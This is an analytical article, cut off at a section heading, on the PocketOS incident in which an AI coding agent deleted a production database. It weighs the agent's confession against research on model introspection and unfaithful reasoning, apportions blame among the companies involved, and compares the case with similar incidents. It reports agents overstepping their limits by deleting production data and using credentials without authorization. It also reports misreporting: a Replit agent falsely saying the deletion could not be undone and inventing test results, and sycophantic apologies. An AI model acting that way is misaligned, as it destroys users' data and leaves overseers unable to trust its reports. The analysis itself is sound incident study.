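| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning it wrote before the deletion | None |
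| It was trying to "fix" the credential mismatch | Reasoning it wrote before the deletion | Crane's account, which may rest on the confession |
| It should have asked first | No record could; this is a judgement | Not applicable |

The agent's statements about events are useful mainly as a list of things to check. Until someone checks them, they are weak evidence, because agents sometimes get even simple facts about their own work wrong, as some did in Kaya and colleagues' database experiment. Railway may be able to check one statement without Cursor's help. If the agent had looked up the volume through the API before deleting it, Railway's servers would have received that request. Railway has not said whether they did.

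The statements about causes are harder to use. "I guessed" implies that the agent considered which environments the deletion would affect and assumed an answer. But it may never have considered this, or it may have read a list of volumes and copied the wrong identifier. The remedy depends on which happened, because clearer labels would help an agent that copied the wrong identifier but not one that never looked at a list.

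Crane's account agrees with the confession about the motive, but the two may not be independent. Crane wrote that the agent decided on its own initiative to "fix" the problem, and the agent wrote that it decided on its own to "fix" the credential mismatch. Both accounts put "fix" in quotation marks, so Crane may have taken the motive from the confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* urged caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

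The expressions of fault are the weakest evidence in the confession. A human confession carries weight because people seldom admit fault without a reason when they could lose a job or their freedom. The model faced no such risk and, if anything, tended to agree with unhappy users. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and Live Science raised it in its article on the deletion.

AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* shows how easily ChatGPT can be made to apologize. The writer got an apology by bringing up a conversation that never took place, in which ChatGPT had supposedly urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive.

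A Railway customer, momento, described a more serious exchange in the Hacker News thread. Momento had asked Railway's own agent to enlarge a database volume, then told it that the data was gone. The agent apologised before checking what had happened. When momento asked why the volume was moving to the US, the agent answered that the settings still pointed to Europe. Momento repeated the claim, and the agent stated as fact that the volume had moved. In the exchange as posted, the agent changed its account without reporting any new check, though momento may well have been right.

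ServiceNow gave the PocketOS confession more credit, arguing that the model "understood the rules and could articulate exactly what it did wrong". The confession does show that the model could state a sensible standard of conduct, but the model wrote it after learning that the deletion was a disaster. To find out whether it would have recognised the danger beforehand, someone would have to describe the situation to it without revealing the outcome and ask what it should do.

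Admitting the mistake also doesn't make the agent less likely to repeat it. One commenter compared the agent with a junior developer who had wiped every environment at their company and learned from it. But the model doesn't change during a conversation, and a new session normally starts with no knowledge of the last one unless somebody includes that information in the instructions.

### The argument that it explains nothing

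Several commenters argued that the confession was no evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote its answer by continuing the text in its context. By the time Crane asked his question, that text showed that something had gone badly wrong and included rules that the deletion seemed to break. The model had also learned from many accounts of engineers who carelessly destroyed a database. A first-person version of that story would be a likely continuation whatever had led to the command. One commenter thought the confession read like a harsh Hacker News comment rewritten in the first person.

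A model can give a wrong account of its own workings. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of how they add.

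That example shows that an explanation can be wrong, but the critics' argument holds only if the model had no better basis for its explanation than a plausible story.

### Recorded reasoning

The most direct reply is that the model could have reread its own reasoning. Models such as Opus 4.6 can write out reasoning before they act, and that text may still have been in the session when Crane asked his question. It isn't known whether the agent wrote any reasoning about the volume, or whether Cursor still included it by then. Agent products often drop or summarise earlier parts of long sessions.

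Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model's answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints presented as unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

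These were older models, and a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. A task with many steps, such as tracing a failed login, probably produces more written reasoning, because the model relies on its notes to keep track of what it has tried. Reasoning from before the deletion would therefore be worth reading, and unlike the confession, it could not have been influenced by the outcome or Crane's question.

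### Access to internal states

The model might also have had some access to its earlier internal activity. When a model processes a session again, it computes nearly the same internal states for the earlier text as before, and it uses those states to write the next word. Information about why it chose a command could in principle still be in them, though it is unclear how well models can report it. A commenter called pierrekin was therefore partly wrong to argue that a model answering "why did you do that" is no longer the same "brain instance" and can only invent reasons from what the session recorded.

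*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, that tested whether models can notice changes to their own internal activity. The researchers found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in all capitals. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. They added the pattern in some trials and nothing in control trials. When they injected the pattern at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Some other models did so less often. In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred one.

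Another experiment in the same work is closer to Crane's question. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. Normally the model called the word an accident. When they also injected the matching concept into the model's internal activity from before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. It therefore seemed to consult its earlier internal states when judging what it had intended, but it sometimes made up a reason for choosing the word.

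Commenters in the thread disagreed about what this research showed. XenophileJKO wrote that it disproved the claim that models have no access to their earlier thoughts, while sumeno quoted Anthropic's own statement that models fail to demonstrate introspection "most of the time". A third commenter's description, "limited and unreliable access", fits the evidence best. Sumeno's objection still matters in practice, because a user can't tell when the access has worked. Although a model can say no when asked whether it notices an injected thought, it nearly always gives a reason when asked why it deleted a database.

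These experiments used artificial thoughts and single words. None involved an agent explaining a long series of actions, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of how likely the PocketOS confession is to be correct.

### Was it the same session?

The model could have used the agent's earlier reasoning and commands to answer Crane only if he asked his question in the session in which the agent deleted the volume. In a new session, it would have had Cursor's instructions, the project rules and whatever Crane told it.

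ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane about this on camera. The company's article gives the question but refers readers to the video for his answer. Crane commented repeatedly in the Hacker News thread but didn't address the point.

The confession probably came from the same session as the deletion. Crane wrote that he asked "the agent" why it did it, which would be an odd way to describe opening a new chat. A new session could have quoted the rules, but Crane would have had to tell it about the staging volume and the credential mismatch, which the confession also mentions. He could have done so in his question, which is another reason the question's exact wording matters.

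### The comparison with people

When critics dismissed the confession as invented after the fact, a commenter called vidarh replied that people also invent explanations for their actions afterward. He cited research on split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In a 1970s experiment, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowy scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken claw to the left, which controls speech. The patient's left hand, guided by the right hemisphere, picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it gave a reason based on the chicken claw.

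Another commenter objected that a damaged brain reveals little about healthy ones. But people with intact brains also misjudge their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None named position as a reason, and when asked whether it had influenced them, nearly all said no.

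This is a good argument against demanding that a model explain itself more reliably than people do. It doesn't make the model's explanation any more reliable, and the similarity between the two cases may be superficial. People usually remember something of what they believed at the time, even if they never put it into words. An engineer who says "I thought the key only worked in staging" may be wrong, but is often reporting a real memory. A model's access to its earlier states is much less well established. However, a model can reread an exact transcript, and researchers can run it again from the same point, which nobody can do with an engineer.

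### Why the confession dominated the coverage

Crane put the confession in his title and called it "the agent on the record, in writing". It was also the easiest part of the story to quote, because readers could understand "I violated every principle I was given" without the background needed to see what is wrong with an account-wide token. Reporters had few other details about what had happened inside Cursor, because the session log was unpublished and two of the three suppliers were silent.

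Live Science used that line as its headline. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* put the line about guessing directly under its headline. In Mallett's headline, the agent apologises, though the published text contains admissions but no apology. Gizmodo was more sceptical and argued that a chatbot can't really confess. It added that so forceful a confession would make a boss worry that the mistake was his own. That also reads too much into the confession, since a model that readily accepts blame will do so whether or not its user was at fault.

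The confession also helped Crane's case against Cursor, because it seemed to prove that the agent knew the rules and broke them. But he didn't need it, because the project rules and the deletion command show that written instructions failed to prevent the deletion, and both exist independently of the agent's explanation.

People had asked agents for admissions before. *Do not yell at the language model* reports that when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database in 2025, its user had it write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff. Goedecke, who wrote the piece, thought forcing a model to admit a mistake was "a really bad idea". Pierrekin suggested that people do it anyway because, between humans, "why did you do that?" is usually a request for reassurance that the other person cares about the same things. He admitted feeling the same urge with a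 machine.

Headlines about later incidents have also featured the agent's admission of fault. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent deleted 48,000 files and "then apologized for doing so". The Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also quotes the agent blaming its "own carelessness".

### What an investigation would use instead

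ServiceNow advised companies to demand "real session logs, not AI-generated narratives". An investigator of the PocketOS deletion would want the complete session log and Railway's records of requests made with the token, matched by time.

A log shows the order of events, but it may not show which of them contributed to the deletion. To test that, the investigator could run the same model again from just before the decision, with a simulated Railway account in place of the real one. The model's choices vary, so each version of the situation would need perhaps a hundred runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent deleted the volume in 40 of 100 runs with the original text, but in only 5 of 100 when the volume was labeled "production". That would be good evidence that the missing label contributed. The investigator could also change the wording of the rules or remove the token, and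 compare the results in the same way.

The confession could supply ideas for these tests. Vidarh recommended treating a model's explanation as a suggestion about what in the text triggered its behaviour, and said models sometimes identify something useful. If the agent really assumed the deletion would be limited to staging, adding a sentence about how Railway's volumes work should make it delete the volume less often.

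An investigator could also test the confession by putting Crane's question to the model many times from the same transcript and checking whether it gave the same cause each time. Another commenter, jayd16, argued that a different model or a person reading the session would produce an equally fictional account. This suggests giving the transcript to another company's model and asking it to answer as the agent. If its answer closely matched the confession, the confession might still be true, but there would be no reason to think the agent had drawn on anything beyond the transcript. Nobody seems to have published either test, and both would require the full session log and the wording of Crane's question.

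## Who was responsible

The agent blamed only itself in its confession, but it can't pay damages or lose its job. In jeremyccrane's Hacker News thread, the commenter amluto wrote that people can be accountable for their actions and AI agents can't, and Crane replied "Yep." The public argument was therefore about the people and companies involved, and much of it was critical of Crane. Baba Aissa's (2026) article for the French site Numerama is titled *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault").

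People argued about what caused the loss, who could have prevented it and who should answer for it, often without separating these questions. For instance, the commenter tripleee wanted Crane's headline to read "I deleted our production database using AI", arguing that nobody can blame AI any more than they can blame SSH, a program for controlling remote computers. This makes sense as a view of who should answer for the deletion, but it explains the cause poorly, because SSH runs the commands its user gives it, while the agent apparently chose this one itself.

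### What "rogue" means

Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions. The token was valid and the agent was PocketOS's. But within days Railway gave its API the same undo period as its dashboard, which suggests that the agent was not the whole problem.

By Crane's account, the agent was rogue in the sense that a "rogue trader" is, because it worked on PocketOS's task by means that nobody had authorized. A rogue trader breaks an employer's rules while using the employer's access, sometimes to make money for the employer. In discussions of AI safety, "rogue" usually has a stronger meaning and describes an AI that escapes human control or works against the people in charge of it. Nothing known about the PocketOS agent fits that description.

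If one party is responsible in the weaker sense, others can still be to blame. When Nick Leeson's unauthorized trades bankrupted Barings in 1995, investigators also blamed the bank, which had let him settle his own trades.

Abdelwahab compared the agent to "Son of Anton", a television comedy's AI that "goes rogue" and deletes all the code. But in the series, the AI's creator suggests that it deleted the code because that was the most efficient way to remove the bugs. Later in the post, Abdelwahab described the agent more accurately, writing that it had decided deletion was "a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated".

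In Eficode's *Don't let AI coding agents inherit your trust*, a developer describes a near miss in which an agent began sending commands to a production system without being told to. The developer concluded that the agent "wasn't going rogue" but gathering context, using keys the developer had left accessible. That judgment is fair for an agent that only gathered information, but the PocketOS agent's good intentions excuse it less because it deleted a database.

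### Crane's case against his suppliers

Crane called the deletion "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", without listing PocketOS. He argued that he had paid for the best model available, written safety rules and used a leading coding tool, which was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they were part of Railway's design and affected every customer with production data there.

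Crane's argument is weakest on the token. He wrote that PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone had known it could delete volumes. He thereby conceded that PocketOS left a working credential where an agent could read it, without finding out what the credential could do. A commenter called 9dev answered that Crane had issued the token himself, so checking its permissions was his job. Crane can fairly reply that Railway made those permissions hard to see, which Abdelwahab admitted.

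Crane's claim that he followed the vendors' advice is also doubtful. He summarized Cursor's advice as emphasizing human approval for privileged operations, but he has not said whether PocketOS required that approval.

### The case against PocketOS

The best argument for holding PocketOS responsible is that whoever connects an agent to a company's systems decides what it can reach, and only PocketOS could see the whole arrangement. Anthropic didn't know about the token, Cursor didn't know what the token gave access to, and Railway didn't know that an agent could read it. This argument doesn't depend on whether the suppliers' products were good.

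Critics added that Crane had shown no sign of learning from the incident. One commenter, dpark, wrote that they would never trust data to a company whose report on such a failure was "so clearly intended to shift all blame to others". Another commenter, simonjgreen, noted that Crane never asked whether PocketOS should have tested its backups or kept some with another supplier. The Daily WTF pointed out that the three-month-old copy must have come from outside Railway's volume backups, so PocketOS had once made such copies and then apparently stopped.

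Some accusations go beyond the evidence. The Daily WTF wrote that PocketOS had put the token in source control (the shared history of its code) and had turned off Cursor's protections. Crane said only that the token was in a file, and nobody has published his Cursor settings.

Keeping secrets from an agent is also harder than the critics suggest. Alpert (2025) had explained seven months earlier that desktop operating systems do little to separate the programs that one person runs. People do all their work under a single user account, and there is no good way to let an agent use everything on the computer except the password manager, online banking and a few files of keys. This explains how a careful developer could leave a token exposed, but PocketOS could still have kept a backup with any other storage company.

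The suppliers' design faults, which Dpark called "irrelevant", matter a great deal for prevention, even if they have no bearing on whether PocketOS was careless. Railway's change to its API protects all its customers, including those who delete the wrong volume by hand, whereas PocketOS could protect only its own data.

### Selling autonomy and blaming the user

Other people objected that AI companies promote agents as able to work alone, then blame customers for not supervising them. In *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, Marcus quotes a remark from X that an AI's success is called a miracle of the technology, while its failure is blamed on the human or the prompt. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks blaming users is "half" right. In his view, users should keep off-site backups and watch what their agents do, but the industry has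 encouraged many people who don't know this to build software.

Marcus mainly criticizes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just made a prediction that Marcus took to mean AI would replace even the engineers who design and maintain systems. The engineer and writer Gergely Orosz replied, in Marcus's paraphrase, that the tools can be fully trusted only when someone who already has experience in the field supervises them.

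Amodei's prediction was only a few days old when Marcus wrote, so it can hardly explain how PocketOS had stored its token or arranged its backups. Crane had relied on Cursor's more specific claims about its guardrails, which are better evidence for Marcus's argument than anything Amodei said.

Marcus also concluded that nobody should trust a system that only sometimes obeys its rules. This is too strong, because companies give work to employees who sometimes break rules, and limit the damage by restricting access and keeping backups.

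In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) defended users more strongly than Marcus did. He wrote that people ought to be able to delegate database work safely, even though it is easy to sneer at a developer who gave an agent access to production, and he called such losses "tool failures". His employer, Prisma, sells database tools. His argument would also have excused PocketOS from making backups, which companies needed long before they used agents.

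### Anthropic's share

Crane promised to write about the model's responsibility separately, but Numerama's summary lists Claude Opus among those he held responsible. In the Hacker News thread, 59nadir complained that Crane had barely mentioned Opus, although "the model was the one that issued the tool call".

The argument for holding Anthropic responsible is that, if Crane's account is right, the model deleted a volume without any person choosing to do so. Anthropic had also seen earlier versions of the model take credentials without permission, and had judged the problem too minor to affect the release. In its defense, Anthropic had published these findings, and it did not control the token, Cursor's settings, or Railway's API.

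Disclosing a risk passes some of the responsibility to people who can act on the information. Cursor chooses which models to offer and has engineers who can read a long technical report. A small company that makes car rental software is much less likely to read such a report, and Crane could reasonably expect Cursor to have read it.

Anthropic also has a responsibility that its customers can't take over, because only the developer can reduce wrongful deletions for everyone by changing the model. A commenter called rglullis observed that a language model, unlike an intern, can work for hundreds of millions of customers at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly deletes something important in one session out of a million. A single user could sensibly ignore that risk, but ten million sessions a week would lead to about ten such deletions.

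### Which barriers would have prevented the loss

The table lists the main barriers that failed or were missing. "The loss" means the weekend PocketOS spent without its current data. The answers are based on evidence in the earlier sections, and several are estimates.

| Barrier | Who controlled it | Would it alone have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that asks before deleting anything | Anthropic | Yes, if Crane had refused |
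| Written rules | Cursor and PocketOS | No, because they were in place and failed |
| Approval of each command, or a sandbox without network access | Cursor built them and PocketOS chose the settings | Probably |
| No powerful token in files the agent could read | PocketOS | Yes, unless the agent had found another credential |
| A token that could only manage domains | Railway, which didn't offer one | Yes |
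| A project token, the narrowest API token on offer | PocketOS | Probably not |
| A deletion request that has to name the environment | Railway | Probably, if the agent meant to delete staging |
| A 48-hour undo in the API | Railway | Very likely, apart from a short outage |
| Volume backups that outlast the volume | Railway | Mostly, depending on the age of the newest one |
| A daily copy with another provider | PocketOS | Mostly, apart from up to a day's bookings |
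| A quick way to reach someone who could use the disaster backups | Railway | Mostly, since the recovery itself took 30 minutes |

Nine of these eleven barriers would probably have prevented all or most of the loss, and each of the four companies controlled at least one of the nine. This is why each party could truthfully say that the loss would not have happened without somebody else's failure. In simplified form:

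Loss = M and C and T and D and B

The model chose to delete the volume, and Cursor's software ran the command. The agent had a token that permitted the deletion, Railway carried it out at once, and PocketOS had no recent copy it could restore. The loss required all five of these conditions.

Blame can't be divided by asking how much of the loss each failure caused. Almost nothing would have been lost without Railway's immediate deletion, and the same is true of the model's choice and the exposed token. Each of the five causes therefore accounts for nearly 100% of the loss, which gives a total of about 500%.

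Being a necessary cause isn't enough to make someone responsible anyway, since the deletion also required an internet connection. A better test is whether a party neglected a precaution that was worth its cost. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is now the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose that a daily copy with another provider costs PocketOS $500 a year, mostly in working time, and that a weekend without current data costs it $20,000. The copy is worth making if the chance of such a loss is above 2.5% a year. These figures are invented, but for a company whose customers depend on its database all day, the copy was very probably worth it.

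Railway does no better on this test. Extending its existing undo feature to the API took at most four days, and the change benefits all its customers. For Cursor, the answer depends on whether its software obeyed PocketOS's settings. Anthropic's burden is the hardest to estimate, because a more cautious model would also interrupt users many times when nothing was wrong.

### How an insurance paper scores the case

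*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, published in June, asks whether a company could pass such a loss to an insurer. It gives each case three scores from 0 to 3. PocketOS received the following:

- **Control boundary: 0.** Software would have had to keep the agent within its limits. The paper gives no credit for written instructions, and it also counts the storage of backups with the data as a failure of control.
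- **Evidence: 2.** PocketOS could probably reconstruct what happened well enough for its own purposes, but not to the standard of an insurance claim.
- **Insurance response: 1.** Cyber, professional liability, data restoration or business interruption policies might cover the loss, depending on their wording.

Under the paper's criteria, a company must score at least 2 on every scale for the risk to count as properly transferred. The paper calls any case with a 0 for control "unbounded", whatever the other scores are.

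The low score for control is defensible, but it rests on facts that no one has established. According to the paper, the agent was reportedly told not to touch production, but the two rules that Crane published concern guessing and destructive git commands, and neither mentions production. The paper also treats human approval as a partial control, so PocketOS would arguably deserve a 1 if Cursor was set to ask before running commands. The evidence score looks high, since the session log is unpublished and the paper's rule is to choose the lower score when in doubt. With a 1 on both scales, the diagnosis would change from "unbounded" to "unreconstructable", meaning that PocketOS couldn't prove what had happened.

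According to the paper, insurers might treat an agent more strictly than a careless employee because an agent can act faster and across a whole system, and has no personal accountability to restrain it. Insurers often cover employees' mistakes without demanding technical controls. Many cyber policies require the customer to keep backups separate from the original data, a condition an insurer could have used against PocketOS. It isn't known whether PocketOS had any insurance. The paper's scores are illustrations based on public reports, and nobody has tested them against real claims.

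After paying a claim, an insurer can sometimes take the customer's place and sue whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. The paper mentions Cursor and Railway as vendors that an insurer might pursue. But the insurer normally gets no better rights than its customer had, so the lawsuit would depend on what PocketOS had agreed to.

### What the contracts say

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who turns on automatic execution assumes all the risks of the code that runs, including data loss. A separate clause makes the customer responsible for evaluating the agent's "Suggestions" and for all risks of using them. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reported that Cursor added that clause in June 2025. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates the version in force during the deletion to 13 January 2026 and summarizes users' responsibility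 similarly.

Together, these clauses cover most of the ways the request could have gone through. Crane accepted the risk if he had turned on automatic execution, and he was responsible for evaluating the command if he approved it. He would have a good argument that neither clause applied only if Cursor ran the command against his settings, and even then Cursor limits its liability.

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), last updated in January, makes customers responsible for backups and states that Railway's services are not meant to be the only place where their material is stored. PocketOS may not have been an enterprise customer. According to Railway's summary, the *Terms of Service* for ordinary customers also cover responsibility for credential security, limits on damages and compulsory arbitration.

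Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to decide when a person should review the model's output. But if PocketOS used Claude through a Cursor subscription, Anthropic's customer was probably Cursor, and PocketOS may have had no contract with Anthropic.

| Agreement | Lost data | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | At the customer's risk if automatic execution was on | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
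| Railway (enterprise) | Excluded | Twelve months' fees |
| Anthropic | Excluded | Twelve months' fees |

A customer paying Cursor $50 a month could therefore recover at most $300. Such terms are common in the industry. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, disclaims all liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for what follows when a customer fails to review the output. Cursor advertised guardrails against destroying production environments, but its contract left the customer to bear the loss if they failed.

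Crane could have tried to get around the liability limits in Railway's enterprise agreement by claiming gross negligence, which the limits don't cover and which under California law means an extreme departure from ordinary care. He could have argued that Railway knew deletion needed an undo, since it had built one for the dashboard, and that another customer had lost production data through the API eleven days earlier. Railway could have answered that its documentation warned that deletion was permanent and that the customer had agreed to keep backups. Railway would probably have won, because some other storage companies also make deletion final.

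Under the same agreement, Railway promises 99.5% availability and refunds a full month's fees if availability falls below 95%. PocketOS spent 48 to 60 hours without its current data, about 7% or 8% of April, which would have put availability below that threshold. But the refund covers only downtime caused by defects in Railway's service, and Railway would say that its service had carried out the request it received. Railway's *Use Cases* now states that databases come without an availability guarantee unless the customer arranges one, and advises customers to practice restoring their backups.

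### What the law adds

PocketOS is the obvious party to answer to the rental firms, because they had no say in its choice of agent or hosting company. How much it owes them depends on its contracts with them, not on its contracts with its suppliers. The rental firms' contracts are not public and may limit PocketOS's liability, just as the suppliers' contracts limit theirs.

Blaming the agent would be a poor defense against such a claim. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* discusses a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay CAD 812.02, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and it concerned a false statement rather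 than a deletion. The tribunal also didn't decide what the airline could recover from whoever had supplied the chatbot.

A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a California rental firm sued PocketOS there, PocketOS couldn't use that defense, and Anthropic and Cursor probably couldn't either. The law wouldn't stop Railway from blaming the agent, because Railway neither made nor used it. All four companies could still argue that someone else was partly at fault.

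PocketOS would have a harder time suing Anthropic. Without a contract, it would probably have to claim negligence or a defective product, and American courts often reject such claims when the only harm is financial. Crane still has some time to decide whether to sue Cursor, whose current terms allow a year from the event to bring claims under federal law.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company like PocketOS couldn't use it to recover the cost of a deleted business database, even in the EU, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

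## How the deletion compares with other agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

At least one other company had lost production data to an AI agent before PocketOS did, and agents have destroyed other users' work since. Five other cases, from July 2025 to November 2026, are documented well enough to compare. The useful points of comparison are what the user asked for, what the agent could access, whether an instruction forbade what it did, what it destroyed, and how the user got it back. The main account nearly always comes from the person who lost the data, as it does for PocketOS.

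### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service that hosts software and has an agent that writes it from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) says he blogged about the experience on 12 July. On 18 July he wrote on X that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database". Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives.

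The prohibition in the SaaStr case was clearer than in any of the others. The incident happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page describes repeated instructions not to make changes. SFist (2025) described screenshots in which the agent admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The two rules Crane published in the PocketOS case, by contrast, were about guessing and git commands.

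Lemkin's agent did not have to look for a credential. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones, which suggests that agents building new features could previously reach live data by default. Nine months later, Railway's chief executive reacted to the PocketOS deletion in almost the same words as Masad.

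The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback covering "any database changes", and Kaya and colleagues report that this feature restored the data. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have rebuilt the data by hand unnecessarily. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the answer. The agent also produced fake data and invented test results, according to the AI Incident Database. Nobody has reported anything similar at PocketOS.

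The evidence for the deletion is stronger here than at PocketOS in one respect, because the company that built the agent publicly confirmed the agent's actions. The evidence for the motive is no better, because the widely quoted statement that the agent "panicked" came from the agent itself.

The agent's apology letter is also less informative than it looks, because unless there were two letters, it was about something other than the deleted database. Goedecke connected the grovelling letter that Lemkin had the agent write with the deletion, but in the day-by-day account in Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked for an apology email by the eighth day of the project and discovered the deletion on the ninth.

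### Deletions aimed at something disposable

In three of the cases, somebody or some program had a legitimate reason to delete something, and the agent deleted the wrong thing.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with a platform for online courses. In February 2026, two months before the PocketOS deletion, he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move another of his websites, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He had planned to migrate the site in four steps, running the new version on a subdomain before the final switch. He also wanted the two sites to share infrastructure. Claude advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but he went ahead.

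The work used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the systems it manages, and its destroy command removes everything on that list. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The goal was to clean up duplicates. Kaya and colleagues attribute the deletion to a destroy command run against a stale state file. That file must have listed the live systems of DataTalks.Club.

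The command removed the site's network, its services, and a database with two and a half years of records. It also removed the database's automated snapshots, so Grigorev, like Crane, lost the data and its most recent copies together. The recovery was also similar, as the data was restored a day later from a snapshot that AWS's support staff held internally. Grigorev says in the full title of his post that he now pays 10% more for AWS, presumably for a higher level of support.

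Grigorev's account differs from Crane's mainly in tone. He titled it "How I Dropped Our Production Database", although an agent ran the command. He blames himself and so has less reason to exaggerate the agent's part, which probably makes his account the most dependable of the six on how the mistake happened.

The second case, from late July, involved Claude Opus 5, a later model than the one at PocketOS. A developer who posts on Reddit as Alone_Ad_3375 was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that he connected Claude Code directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let the agent run commands and fix structural problems in the database on its own.

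The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through a series of scripts called migrations. One Prisma command, `migrate diff`, compares two versions of a structure. It can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties before replaying the migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of migrations. Two of the tables, for blog posts and API keys, weren't in that set and disappeared. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and their reviews.

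A person reviewing each command might well have approved this one, because "diff" normally means a comparison that changes nothing. The tool's design also makes the mistake easy for people. In August, a Railway customer who did not mention using an agent lost production data by entering the live database's address in the same kind of field.

The agent soon stopped and admitted to the developer that it had destroyed the database. He recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, but the site still needed unplanned reconstruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the loss to 28 July. One of the three reports it lists says early August, which can't be right because Antipov published his article on 30 July.

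The third case, in September, involved files rather than a database. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair software that analyzes historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One of the tasks was to refresh a second copy of the project. According to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the existing script could not refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

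That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script should have removed only the junctions, but it followed them into the working project and deleted files there. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The developer believes the other 48,218 were his live files. The deletion lasted 103 seconds and damaged the project's Git history, which was stored inside the project. He had no current copy elsewhere, and no outlet that covered the case has reported a recovery.

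Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". Antipov doesn't mention this instruction, and Cross's article is a short retelling, so the quote needs confirmation from the developer's own post. If he did write it, the agent seems to have been trying to obey by deleting only the copy, without realizing that parts of the copy led back to the original. Stricter wording would not have helped, but a sandbox that blocked changes outside the copy would have. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux layer.

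Developers lost their home directories in two more cases in August, both reported by Tom's Hardware. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an earlier error. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a variable collision, in which two pieces of code use one name for different things. Anthropic's safety system had also switched that session to the older Opus 4.8, which may have contributed, according to the article.

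### Lecture notes lost over lunch

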